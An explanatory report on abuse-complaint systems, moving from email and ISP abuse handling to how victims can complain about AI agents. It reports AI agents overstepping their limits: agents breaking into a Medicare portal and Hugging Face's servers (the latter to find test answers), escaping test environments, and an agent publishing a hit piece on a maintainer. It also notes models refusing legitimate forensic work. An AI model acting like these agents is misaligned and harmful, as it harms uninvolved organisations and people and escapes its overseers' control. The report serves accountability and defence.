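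The list had little power over large companies. In *rfc-ignorant RBL*, krafft (2003) looked up two well-known domains and found that aol.com apparently didn't accept mail to abuse@ and amazon.com didn't accept mail to postmaster@. He thought blocking the domains would be harsh and doubted it would persuade the companies to change.

The list could also penalise domain owners for something they could hardly change. By 2012 it included every address under .be, .eu and .dk, the domains for Belgium, the European Union and Denmark, according to a complaint quoted by Swiger (2012) in *DSN for Matus*. They were listed apparently because their public ownership records didn't directly show an email address. Swiger thought the listings were fairly accurate but questioned what they meant. He recommended using them as only one factor in a spam score, because a domain without a working abuse@ mailbox may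 never have sent any spam.

Balling closed the list in 2012, saying that blocklists had become much less useful and that the old hardware was no longer worth running. According to SpamAssassin's *RFC-Ignorant.org*, the list stopped taking new entries on 20 September and was due to start reporting every domain as clean ten days later, so that administrators who missed the announcement wouldn't lose mail. Two attempts to revive it had achieved little by early 2014.

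### How far similar providers differ

If every provider faced the same incentives and responded to them the same way, similar providers would have similar amounts of abuse. *The Role of Internet Service Providers in Botnet Mitigation* (van Eeten, Bauer and colleagues, 2010) tested this with data from a spam trap that had received 63 billion messages from about 138 million IP addresses between 2005 and 2008. Most spam at the time came from botnets, groups of infected machines under a criminal's control, so the study treated an address that sent spam as a sign of an infected machine. It then matched these addresses to 200 internet providers in 40 countries.

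The infections were remarkably concentrated:

- The 200 providers accounted for 63–69% of all the addresses in the world that sent spam.
- The top 50 accounted for more than half.
- The top ten accounted for about 30%.

The final version of the OECD study added data for 2009. *OECD Study Nudges World Broadband ISPs to Crackdown on Botnets and SPAM* (MarkJ, 2010) reports that the 200 providers' share of infected machines in that version was 60–74%. Although thousands of smaller providers exist, most of the infected machines were therefore on the networks of established companies that a regulator could easily find.

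The number of infected machines typically differed about a hundredfold between providers of similar size, and often tenfold or more even within one country. Competitors in the same country share the same laws and market, so they evidently had a good deal of choice about how much to do about infections. The differences also lasted, with 34 providers among the 50 with the most infected machines in all four years.

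Low prices don't seem to explain why some operators neglect complaints. Van Eeten and colleagues found no link between a provider's revenue per customer and its infection rate, though they had revenue figures for only about a quarter of their observations. Their main statistical model explained only about 36% of the variation in infections per subscriber.

Counting addresses is an imprecise way to count machines, but the main patterns held when the researchers checked them against daily averages and spam volume. A harder problem is that a provider that blocks port 25 may seem to have few infected machines because those machines can't reach the spam trap directly.

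A provider that handles some complaints may still be dealing with only a small part of the problem. Van Eeten and colleagues describe a provider with more than four million customers that contacted about 1,000 of them a month. If just 1% of its customers had an infected machine, it would have had more than 40,000 customers to contact.

### Naming the worst offenders

Customers could pressure negligent operators by choosing better ones, but they have no good way to compare them. Researchers at the University of Texas tested whether publishing comparative figures would help. *Cybersecurity Policies Design and Evaluation* (He, Lee and colleagues, 2015) describes the experiment, which later appeared in the *Journal of Cybersecurity* as *How Would Information Disclosure Influence Organizations' Outbound Spam Volume?* (2016).

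The researchers randomly divided 7,919 American organisations into three equal groups. The control group received nothing. At the end of January and again in March 2014, organisations in the other two groups received emails listing how much spam was leaving their network, their rank within their industry and the IP addresses responsible, with a link to a web page showing the results. The page was private for one group, while the other learned that anyone could look up its results on the researchers' website.

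The private emails made no significant difference. When the results were also public, organisations that had been sending a lot of spam sent significantly less. He and colleagues also found that organisations were influenced by how others in their industry were doing.

Both groups received the same information, so that information doesn't explain the difference between them. Knowing which of their addresses were sending spam wasn't enough to make the organisations in the private group act. Detailed reports did help in the experiments on cleaning up hacked websites, but those reports mostly reached hosting companies with staff who handle complaints. The Texas emails went to all kinds of organisations, many of which probably had no abuse desk. The Texas experiment was also limited to the United States and measured only spam.

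Andrew Whinston, one of the researchers, wants the American government to fund an independent body that tracks organisations' security and publicly names the worst offenders, according to McCombs School of Business' *Spam Shaming to Improve Cybersecurity*. The experiment gives this idea some support. But a public body would have to measure carefully, since a mistake could drive away a company's customers.

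### AbuseHUB and the case for regulation

Nine Dutch providers worked with the registry for .nl domains and the national research network to set up AbuseHUB, a clearing house that collects data on infected machines and passes it to the network responsible. The government paid part of the development cost. AbuseHUB's members served over 90% of the Dutch broadband market.

*Evaluating the Impact of AbuseHUB on Botnet Mitigation* (2016), the official evaluation by van Eeten, Lone and colleagues, reported mixed results. Dutch internet providers had some of the lowest infection rates among 60 countries, and only Finland's providers consistently did better. But the Netherlands already ranked well in 2011, and its improvement had begun before AbuseHUB started operating. Van Eeten and colleagues called the evidence that AbuseHUB had sped up the cleanup "inconclusive".

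They had no doubt that members now received better data, but members with access to the same data still differed by up to a factor of ten in some measures of infection. Providers had earlier waited for two independent sources to agree before they contacted a customer. This protected customers from false alarms, but such sources barely overlap, so providers rarely had to act on a report.

Networks outside AbuseHUB accounted for about 20% of Dutch infections in 2010 and an average of 39% by the time of the evaluation, so members had improved faster than non-members. AbuseHUB may have helped them, or the more conscientious providers may have been the ones that joined. Van Eeten and colleagues worried about free riders, which spend nothing on abuse handling but benefit as the whole sector's reputation improves. They wanted the government to encourage these companies to join and to start publishing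 figures on abuse.

Regulation can make companies act when they wouldn't do so voluntarily. In 2008, Ross Anderson and colleagues proposed making internet providers pay fixed damages if they didn't respond promptly to requests to remove infected machines. The damages would make neglect more expensive without themselves blocking innocent customers, though a provider might respond by suspending people too readily.

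In practice, the two approaches overlap. Under pressure from their government, Australia's largest providers drew up a "voluntary" code around 2010 for contacting customers with infected computers. A market-wide agreement also helps each provider because, as Clayton points out, they all have similar costs if they all deal with botnets, so none has to worry that a careless competitor will undercut its prices.

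Nobody seems to have directly compared a voluntary scheme with a legal duty. In the 2010 study, providers had fewer infected machines per subscriber in countries that belonged to the London Action Plan, an international effort against spam. But the relationship reversed in one of the statistical models, so it is weak evidence that government action works. Some laws may discourage providers from acting, as the lawyers' worries about monitoring suggest.

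A government could also pay for part of the cleanup. Clayton proposed that a customer with an infected computer pay $20 or $30 for a technician to clean it and that the government cover the rest. He estimated that this could cost taxpayers less than a dollar per person per year. The subsidy would address the biggest cost of cleanup for AbuseHUB's members, which was still customer support.

### Accountability without an internet police

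The discussion that Grobecker started on RIPE's mailing list in 2026 came back to who can make an operator act. One participant thought abuse reporting had more or less stopped working, except between people who know each other. He argued that little would change while operators faced no accountability. As an example, he cited well-regarded companies that carry traffic for IP addresses no registry has allocated. A public report has shown this for years, and nothing happens to those companies.

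But the same participant thought real accountability would effectively require an "internet police", which international law made unlikely until a large enough government insisted on it. He also saw that the registries would have trouble policing operators. RIPE NCC currently has no mandate to do much about a member that neglects complaints. If it started expelling members, as Denis Walker's suggestion would require, a bad operator could register a new company in another country and apply again, and the registry might not recognise the people behind it.

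There are also good reasons to be wary of giving a registry this power. The registry would have to judge how well thousands of companies handle complaints, and APNIC's staff were already reluctant to review forwarding arrangements. Withdrawing a provider's addresses could also affect every customer who uses them.

The participant proposed instead that several independent groups publish lists of networks that handle complaints properly. A network could trust those on two out of three lists and limit traffic from everyone else. He raised most of the objections himself: newcomers would need a way onto the lists, companies left off them might sue, good operators also make mistakes, and the internet might split in two.

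His plan would need no police, but like blocklists, it would depend on networks being willing to restrict each other's traffic. Networks have done this to small providers for years, but doing it to a large one is much harder.

### Where pressure fails

A large provider loses little by blocking a small one, whose customers may send it only a few messages a day. But a small provider that blocks a large one cuts off its own customers from a big part of the internet, and they will blame it. Clayton adds that pressure from blocklists generally works slowly and has a fairly small effect. He therefore didn't expect the market to ensure that operators spend enough on their abuse desks, except over a very long time.

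In an earlier paper, Moore, Clayton and Anderson argued that much of the world's bad traffic came from providers that were "too big to block". The 2010 data supports only part of this. The largest providers sent the most spam in total, but slightly less per subscriber than small ones. Van Eeten and colleagues suggest that size may force a provider to automate its abuse handling, which makes each case cheaper. Large providers may therefore be hard to punish but not especially negligent.

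Resellers also weaken the pressure on hosting companies to act on complaints. A company that rents 500 servers to a reseller would lose the income from all 500 if it closed the reseller's account, and it would disconnect the reseller's honest customers. It can also say that the abuser is the reseller's problem.

Some hosts make money from abuse. Van Eeten and Bauer explain that when complaints become expensive, an operator can either reduce the abuse or stop answering. A host whose customers are mostly criminals will prefer to stop answering, because they are paying to be left alone. A block on its outgoing email won't produce 30,000 calls if few of its customers send ordinary email, and a bad reputation may even attract business.

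The companies that connect such a host to the internet can still disconnect it, as McColo's providers did in 2008. Evron (2008) wrote in *Cyber Crime an Economic Problem* that every network operator eventually has to choose between removing a bad customer and waiting for the police, and thought the answer should already be obvious.

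## Where can someone harmed by an AI agent complain now?

Someone harmed by an AI agent can complain to the agent's operator, the developer of its model, or the website or host it used, but finding out who these are is hard. In three well-documented cases from 2026, complaints did little to identify or stop the agent. The Australian government learned that an agent had broken into a Medicare website only when OpenAI told it. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, detected an attack on its servers but didn't know whose agents were responsible. A volunteer programmer knew the name of the agent that had attacked his reputation online, but its operator was anonymous.

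### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026 OpenAI had an agent research public spending on medicine in an internal test. On 18 June US time (early on 19 June in Australia), the agent got into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and read files that weren't public.

Services Australia, the agency responsible for the website, didn't notice the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later said investigators would examine why the government's systems had failed to detect it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Even a perfect complaints channel at OpenAI would not have helped here, because the victim didn't know it had anything to complain about.

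OpenAI eventually found the breach while reviewing billions of its own training and test runs. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages, which a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November:

| Date in Australia | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the website |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach |
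| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | The agency's security staff see the email |
| 14 September | After a weekend, they start checking whether the flaw is real |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw, rate the incident's impact as "low" and take the website offline at 6 p.m. |
| 16 September | The Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency, contacts OpenAI |
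| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |

OpenAI therefore notified the government about four weeks after documenting the breach and almost 12 weeks after the breach itself. The company said it had spent the time between discovery and notice "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Albanese also called the way OpenAI had notified the government unacceptable. The company had written to a public mailbox for reporting security problems, which staff checked once a day.

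The email itself was a fairly good report, complete enough that many abuse desks would be glad to get it. It explained that an OpenAI model had found a way to run instructions on the server without a password. It listed what the model had read, said OpenAI had found no evidence of access to patient records, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

But OpenAI described the problem as a "security vulnerability", and the agency treated it as one. Staff first checked whether the flaw existed, which is a sensible way to handle a tip from a stranger, but this notice came from the company whose agent had already used the flaw. A phone call clearly telling the agency's security team that an intrusion had taken place might have saved several days. The agency is also responsible for some of the delay, since it took more than five and a half days to switch off the website after receiving the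 email.

The government and OpenAI then had to decide when to tell everyone else. On 18 September a member of the minister's staff noticed news reports that OpenAI would publish some incidents within six business days. Garrett McDonald, the agency's chief information security officer, planned to ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach unless both sides consented. Organisations have good reason to want time to fix a flaw before attackers hear about it. But OpenAI's models had been active on several Australian government websites, and other victims may not know to check their own logs until somebody publishes the news.

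Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, saying "Our response here was not good enough," The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports. He promised that OpenAI would in future notify affected parties immediately, even with partial information, and keep them updated. The company was also reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 for other breaches, and Kwon said it would support a legal duty to report them. A week earlier, OpenAI had promised a task force with independent Australian experts to focus on better notification and coordination with the government, NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website* reports.

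These promises should help if OpenAI keeps them, but they cover warnings from the company to its victims. A victim who notices a problem first still has to find the right person at the right company.

Other victims may also be unaware. Anthropic discovered that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*. A developer can detect such cases more easily because it can search its records of what its agents did, while a victim may see only a few unusual requests among thousands.

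### Hugging Face and OpenAI

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers while looking for the answers to a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face didn't need an outside report to discover the attack, because its own monitoring system flagged it. Its staff contained the intrusion, then reconstructed it from a log of more than 17,000 events.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) correctly attributed the attack to a system of autonomous AI agents. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement but still didn't know which model the agents used. The clinic with the false bookings has no security team that could have established even that an AI agent was responsible.

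Looking up the attacker's IP address might not have led to OpenAI, because one agent had taken over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and launched the attack from it. A complaint to Modal could have helped close that route, but the customer it led to would have been another victim.

Hugging Face also had trouble examining the evidence. It first tried commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the log was full of real attack commands and they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines. Few small organisations could do the same, so safeguards against misuse may make it harder for some victims to prove a complaint.

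The technical report that OpenAI published in August explains how the two companies found the source:

1. On 17 July, OpenAI read about the attack and contacted Hugging Face as a customer. It wanted to know whether its own data was affected.
2. On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. Nothing yet connected this with Hugging Face.
3. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in someone's account at a third company. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials.
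4. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them, because its attacker had taken the same ones. The name of an OpenAI server and the same third-party account had also come up in its own investigation.

Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked for help revoking the credentials. OpenAI made its part in the attack public the next day.

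The companies therefore identified the source a week after the attack ended, when they compared evidence. It's unclear when Hugging Face noticed the server name or whether its staff understood what it meant. If the staff had known where at OpenAI to send the name and the times of the attack, the companies might have identified the source sooner.

But contact alone wasn't enough. The companies were already in touch on 17 July, and OpenAI asked only about harm to itself. A complaint would have had to reach someone who could search OpenAI's internal test records, which a customer support team probably couldn't do. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI might have done the same with a complaint.

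An earlier complaint might have reduced the risk to others. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first public statement that Hugging Face had already stopped the activity on its own systems by the time the companies worked together. But OpenAI ended the hacking test only after the alert on 19 July, and until then the same test could have led to an attack on someone else. The agents had also used accounts on four other services. OpenAI said it would continue to notify the owners of affected services directly.

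### An agent with an anonymous operator

The third victim, Scott Shambaugh, noticed the harm at once. In February 2026 Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the charting software matplotlib, rejected a code change from a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun. The project required contributions to come from people. The account, which was running on the agent software OpenClaw, replied with a link to a blog post that accused Shambaugh of prejudice (Willison, 2026).

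Shambaugh knew which account had written to him and that the agent called itself MJ Rathbun, but not who ran it. The operator came forward in the middle of the month but remained anonymous. According to The Decoder, he called the agent a "social experiment", denied ordering the post or reading it before it went online, and apologised.

The victim's account, The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, shows how hard it would have been to take a complaint elsewhere. The operator had switched between models from several developers, so no one company could see everything the agent did. A developer that received a complaint might have found only harmless coding work in its records. Even if it had cut the agent off, the operator could have continued with another company's model. Spammers on Genuity's network did much the same by opening new accounts, but this operator was already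 using the alternatives.

The operator could have stopped the agent, but he left it running for six days after the post and never explained why. When it reported that people were reacting badly, he told it to "act more professional". The agent later published an apology, but the original post stayed online.

Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, but he asked GitHub not to delete the agent's account because he wanted a public record of what had happened. This is an unusual request for an abuse desk, which normally treats removing an account or a page as a success, but removal here would have destroyed some of the evidence. The account soon became inactive, which gave Shambaugh most of what he wanted, though he couldn't verify that the operator had switched the agent off.

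He also couldn't establish how much of the attack was the agent's own doing. After studying the case closely, he estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted without direct instructions, a 20% chance that the operator had ordered or approved the post, and a 5% chance that a person had pretended to be an AI. If a complaints channel accepted only harm by AI agents, he would have had to decide this question before using it, even though his complaint about the post would have been just as strong if a person had written it.

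The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, also has an entry that collects press reports about the case. Anyone can submit an incident through a link on the database's pages, such as *Report 6870*. An entry helps researchers and journalists find similar cases, but the database has no control over any agent.

### What a website can learn about its visitor

Shambaugh at least had the agent's account name. A website that an agent merely visits usually has only the user-agent string and IP address in its server log. Anyone can copy the string of a well-known agent, so a clinic that relied on the string alone might accuse the wrong company.

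The clinic can use the IP address to find an abuse contact. But as the Hugging Face attack showed, the address may belong to an intermediary that the agent is using without permission.

A signed request is better evidence. An IETF working group called Web Bot Auth has been developing a standard way for bots and agents to sign what they send, which works roughly like this:

1. The agent operator creates two matching keys. It keeps one secret and publishes the other at its own domain.
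2. For each request, the agent's software uses the secret key to sign certain details, such as the name of the website and the time. It can also add a header that tells the website where to find the public key.
3. The website fetches the public key and checks the signature.

If the signature is valid, the request came from someone who holds the operator's secret key. DKIM links an email to a domain in a similar way. The clinic could then write to the abuse@ mailbox at the operator's domain, if there is one.

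A companion draft from 2025 went further and described a "signature agent card" on which the operator can publish facts about its bot, including its name, purpose and a list of contacts. This would be the nearest equivalent to a registry's abuse contact, but the contacts were optional, and the draft did not require the operator to answer.

The signature also doesn't identify the user who set the task. If a company runs an agent for a million people, the clinic learns the company's name but depends on the company being able to find the right session in its records. The clinic can help by giving exact times and copies of the signed requests. However, ordinary web server logs usually leave out the signature headers, and the clinic can't recover them later, so it needs to be recording them before the agent makes a booking.

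Signing is also voluntary, and ChatGPT Agent was the only agent in Staufer and colleagues' index that signed its requests. Even if every legitimate agent did, a missing signature would show only that the visitor was a person, an older program or someone with a reason to hide.

### What OpenAI's complaint forms cover

Suppose the clinic has good evidence that its visitor was an OpenAI agent. OpenAI's models were behind two of the three cases above, so its complaint channels are a useful example. The most general is a web form, *Report Content*, which accepts reports of illegal content and possible violations of the company's policies. Readers of a shared ChatGPT conversation can report it without signing in, according to OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?*. People can also report advertisements and GPTs, which are customised versions of the chatbot, within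 ChatGPT. A separate form takes complaints about OpenAI's compliance with Australia's Online Safety Act.

| Channel | Who it is for | What they can report |
|---|---|---|
| Report Content form | The public | Illegal content and policy violations |
| Button on a shared conversation | Anyone who opens the link | That conversation |
| Reporting options in ChatGPT | People who use ChatGPT | A GPT or an advertisement |
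| Australian form | Users who live in Australia | OpenAI's compliance with the Online Safety Act |

Only the first of these suits the clinic, though not perfectly. It has a field for any web addresses that lead directly to the content. A false booking has no public address, and the only page the clinic could name is its own. However, the form also includes a question about whether the "content or activity" is illegal, so a complaint about what an agent did isn't clearly out of place. The clinic would have to describe the bookings in the box for additional information.

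The complaint should also include details that the form doesn't request, because OpenAI would need them to find the account responsible. The most useful would be the log details that a host's abuse desk would ask for, plus the user-agent strings and any signatures.

OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* says the company can limit or terminate a user's access to its products, so it has the power to act on such a complaint. OpenAI says it responds to notices from outsiders and reports from users, but describes both as reports about "content violations". It aims to review them as quickly as possible and sets no deadline.

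According to the form, complainants should receive an acknowledgement. OpenAI will also tell them whether it took enforcement action, "as appropriate", so the company can decide when to say nothing. If it acts, it notifies the "content owner", who in the clinic's case would presumably be the user who set the task. OpenAI keeps reports confidential, but a user who had sent an agent to make 400 bookings at one clinic could easily guess who had complained.

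There is a little evidence about how well the form works. In September 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, used it to report 20 harmful answers from ChatGPT about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. It sent the reports from the account of an invented 13-year-old girl in Ireland. CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* records only one reply within two weeks, which took seven days and didn't identify the report it was answering.

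The test was small, and CCDH submitted all 20 reports from one account on one day, so OpenAI may have grouped them. It measured only replies, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI acted on the reports. The reports were also about a chatbot's answers, and complaints about an agent's effect on a stranger might get more or less attention. Still, someone reporting something as serious as suicide advice could reasonably have expected to hear back, so the clinic shouldn't count on a reply about its bookings.

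### California's reporting route and the .agent domain

People whose complaints a company doesn't resolve might try a public authority. California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI models, requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to give developers and the public a way to report a "critical safety incident".

The definition is narrow and mainly covers catastrophic harm, and deaths or injuries that result from a loss of control over a model or the theft of its weights (the numbers that make it work). It also covers a model that deceives its own developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Neither the clinic's 400 bookings nor the blog post about Shambaugh would qualify. The breaches at Medicare and Hugging Face were more serious, but nobody was hurt, so they would probably qualify only if the models had deceived OpenAI in that way.

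The law requires the office to review reports from developers but only permits it to review those from the public. People can use the office to warn the state about a dangerous model, but someone who wants a particular agent stopped today will need to complain elsewhere.

The anti-abuse industry doesn't seem to have filled the gap. A list of best-practice documents on M3AAWG's website in November 2025 includes one on the security of AI models throughout their life cycle, but none of the titles mentions complaints about AI agents.

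The complaints procedure most like a traditional abuse desk's is for .agent, an internet domain that doesn't exist yet. Open Agent Registry, a company applying to run the domain, published the procedure in its *agent DNS Abuse Policy* (2026). The policy gives an abuse@ address and asks for the domain name, what the complainant saw and when, and any evidence, such as log extracts or screenshots. The company accepts anonymous reports. It promises to acknowledge each report within two business days and to tell the complainant what it did, unless that would harm an investigation or break the law. The owner of the reported domain can appeal.

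These are better terms than many hosting companies offer, and a receptionist could meet the requirements without technical help. But the company would act only on phishing, malware, botnets, pharming (which secretly redirects people to false websites) and spam that delivers any of these. It tells people with complaints about a website's content to contact the site's operator, the hosting provider or the relevant authority. It also says it isn't the right venue for complaints about a service.

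The clinic's complaint would therefore fall outside the policy even if the agent that made the bookings had a .agent name. The agent wouldn't need one, since a program can fill in a form on someone else's website without its own domain. As of August 2026, .agent was still waiting for approval, and nobody had registered a name under it.

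## Which features of abuse handling would work for AI agents?

A fixed complaints address, a three-part report and a list of complaint types would work for AI agents, and an agent operator could adopt them without waiting for anyone else. Penalties and most feedback loops would work only with agents that identify who runs them. Checking that published contacts work would be hardest, because agent operators don't depend on any registry.

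| Feature | Why it worked for networks | Does that hold for AI agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable address | A complainant can look up the company behind a domain or IP address | Only if the agent names its operator |
| Validated contact | A registry can restrict members who fail the check | No, because agent operators don't need a registry |
| Three-part report | The victim has the message, and the sender's network can find it in its logs | Partly, because the victim sees the agent's actions but not the session behind them |
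| Extensible type list | Software ignores any type it doesn't know | Yes |
| Feedback loop | One company sees the complaints, knows the total volume and can block the sender | On some platforms, but not across the web |
| Trusted reporters | A desk learns whose reports are accurate | Yes, but a newcomer may need someone to report for them |
| Penalty for ignoring complaints | Other networks refuse traffic, and the operator's customers notice | Only for agents that identify themselves |

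Nobody seems to have tested these features on complaints about agents, so the right-hand column is a judgement based on how they worked for networks.

### An address the clinic can find

Any agent operator with a domain could open an abuse@ mailbox today. The clinic's problem is finding out which domain to write to.

The latest version of the "signature agent card" proposed in *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) would be a natural place for a complaints address. But the clinic can find the card only through the signature header, which ordinary server logs omit.

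Ordinary logs usually keep the user-agent string, so an operator could also put its complaints address there, as many web crawlers already do with a link. Benecke's proposed header for newsletters similarly carries a complaints address. If someone else copied the string, the complaint would go to the wrong company, but that company could check its own records and say the agent wasn't its own.

A registry could also publish the address. *Agent Identifier RDAP* (Yu, 2026) proposes extending RDAP, the protocol that returns abuse contacts for IP addresses, to agents. A lookup would return an agent's current status and the entity responsible for the agent. The draft doesn't create a mandatory global registry, so the clinic would find only agents whose operators had chosen to register. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes a federation of registries that would tie each agent's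 identity to hardware, partly to stop people from creating fake identities in bulk.

(These documents are Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit to the IETF and which lapse after six months unless someone renews them. The IETF tells readers to treat them as work in progress.)

A voluntary registry would have trouble making operators keep their contacts working. APNIC can enforce its checks because members need their accounts to manage their IP addresses. The nearest substitute for that power would be held by a company that protects websites from bots and lets signed agents through. It could require a working complaints address and test it twice a year, as APNIC does. Operators would have a reason to pass the test, because their users want to reach those websites.

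### The clinic's complaint, written out

If the agent signed its requests and the clinic's web host kept the signatures, the clinic could send the report below. Its three parts come from ARF, but no standard defines the agent fields.

```
To: abuse@agents.example
From: reception@clinic.example
Subject: 400 false bookings by your agent, 3-4 October 2026

TEXT
An automated visitor filled in our booking form 400 times
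between 8:12 a.m. on Saturday 3 October and 9:50 p.m. on
Sunday 4 October 2026 (UTC-4). The names seem invented, and
nobody answers at the phone numbers. Patients can't get an
appointment until 26 October. The requests came from
192.0.2.44 and carried your company's signature.

Please stop your agents from booking with us, keep your records of what this one did, and tell us if any of the bookings is real.

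FIELDS
Report-Type: unwanted-submissions
Version: 1
Agent-Name: ExampleAgent/2.1
Operator-Domain: agents.example
Signing-Key: kX9f-2Lq...
Session-ID: unknown
Source-IP: 192.0.2.44
First-Seen: 2026-10-03T08:12:44-04:00
Last-Seen: 2026-10-04T21:50:09-04:00
Incidents: 400
Actions-Seen: opened booking page; submitted form
Harm: no free appointments until 2026-10-26
Continuing: no new bookings, but the diary is still full
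Request: stop-visits; keep-records; identify-real-bookings

EVIDENCE
Booking 1 of 400
  Reference: CL-7HK2-M9XD
  Time: 2026-10-03T08:12:44-04:00
  Request: POST /book from 192.0.2.44
  User-agent: ExampleAgent/2.1
  Signature-Agent: "https://agents.example"
  Signature-Input: ...
  Signature: ...
(Bookings 2 to 400 are in the attached file.)
```

Shafranovich and colleagues limited each ARF report to a single email. Under that rule, the clinic would have to send 400 reports. A single report is easier for both sides, as long as it gives a time and a reference for every booking so the operator can check any of them. The clinic should leave out the names on the bookings, because some may belong to real patients.

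It can fill in only some of what an investigator would want:

| Information | Can the clinic supply it? |
|---|---|
| Times, IP address, actions and booking references | Yes, from its web server and booking system |
| Harm, whether it continues, and the request | Yes |
| Agent's name | Only the name the visitor gave |
| Operator's domain and signing key | Only if the agent signs and the server keeps the headers |
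| Session and user account | No, only the agent operator can |
| The user's instructions | No, only the agent operator or the user can |
| Model version, tools and memory | No, only the agent operator or model developer can |

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) drew on 23 experts to produce a much longer list of what a report about an attack on an agent should contain. The list includes the agent's message history, its tools, how much autonomy it had, and what it read from and wrote to its memory. The paper suggests that this information could also be useful when an agent causes the harm, as in the OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins.

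An operator investigating the clinic's complaint would need many of these details. For example, a malicious web page may have hijacked the agent, which would make the operator a victim too, like the bakery whose website hosted a phishing page. But no outsider could complete a complaint form that made these fields compulsory. ARF has only three compulsory fields, and an agent format should have similarly few. The operator can add the rest to its own ticket.

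### Finding the right session

An email's Message-ID lets the sending network find the message in its logs. A complaint about an agent usually contains no such identifier. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) calls this an "attribution gap". The victim sees what the agent did, and the company that hosts the model has records of sessions and accounts, but the company can't easily tell which session the complaint is about.

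They propose closing the gap with "canaries", which are distinctive signals that an investigator places where the agent will read them:

1. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, puts an unusual reference code on a page the agent is about to visit.
2. It notes when the agent reads the page.
3. It sends the code and a narrow time window to the company that hosts the model.
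4. The company searches its logs for the code and finds the session and the account.

In tests by Chocron and colleagues, such codes identified the session almost perfectly when the operator wasn't trying to hide. A dishonest operator could strip out the codes before the text reached the model, so the researchers also vary things the agent needs for its task, such as a page's subject, layout and style. Removing that signal makes the agent worse at its job.

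The clinic can't plant canaries now, because the agent had finished by Monday. However, many booking systems show a reference number after each booking. If the agent's model read those pages, the numbers should be in the model host's logs, and the 400 references in the clinic's report would serve as canaries. Chocron and colleagues designed the method for codes placed on purpose, so this use of it is an inference. It wouldn't work if the agent had written a program to submit the form, because the model might never have seen the confirmations. It also wouldn't work if the operator ran the model on its own machines, because there would be no outside company to ask.

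### A short list of complaint types

An expandable list of report types should work for agents as it did for email, because it only requires software to ignore types it doesn't know. Choosing the types is harder. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that incident databases with different definitions may capture different events and record different facts about them. The AI Incident Database accepts cases of "near harm", while AIAAIC, another collection, defines an incident as an event that becomes public. The clinic's bookings would qualify for the AI Incident Database, but AIAAIC would count them only if somebody publicised them.

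A list of complaint types should describe what the complainant saw and leave the operator to work out the cause. Six types would probably be enough to start with: unwanted messages, unwanted form submissions, access without permission, unauthorised transactions, harmful statements about a person, and "other". A receptionist could choose among these without knowing whether someone had hijacked the agent, or even whether the visitor was an agent. The list needs "other" because XARF has no such type, and the clinic could not find a suitable category there. Operators could add types once they had seen enough complaints that needed different evidence.

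### Who could run a feedback loop?

A mailbox provider can run a feedback loop because it sees complaints, knows how much mail each sender delivers and can block the sender. It also has a reason to act, since the people who complain are its own users. No company has quite the same position for AI agents, but some come close:

| Company | Sees complaints | Knows total activity | Can block |
|---|---|---|---|
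| Content delivery network | Rarely | Visits to its customers' websites | Yes, on those websites |
| Code host | Yes | Activity on its own site | Yes, on its own site |
| Agent marketplace | Some | Usually only downloads | New downloads |
| Booking software company | Could add a button | Bookings made through its software | Yes, for those bookings |

A content delivery network, such as Cloudflare, passes visitors' requests to many websites. It can count and block visitors across all of them, but it doesn't know which bookings were false. The websites' owners could report false bookings, and the network has a reason to take their reports seriously because they are its customers. But its figures would cover only websites that use its service, and it could reliably attribute visits to an operator only if the agents signed their requests.

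Code hosts are the closest match. On a site like GitHub, people can report an account. The company can see what else the account has done there and suspend it without knowing whether an AI agent controls it. But the company can't count or stop what the agent does elsewhere, and an anonymous operator can open another account.

An agent marketplace is poorly placed to handle complaints. It usually can't see what an agent does after someone downloads it, and a stranger harmed by the agent is unlikely to know where it came from. Removing the agent from the catalogue wouldn't necessarily stop copies already installed. The marketplace's customers are also the people who make and use agents, not the strangers whom agents harm.

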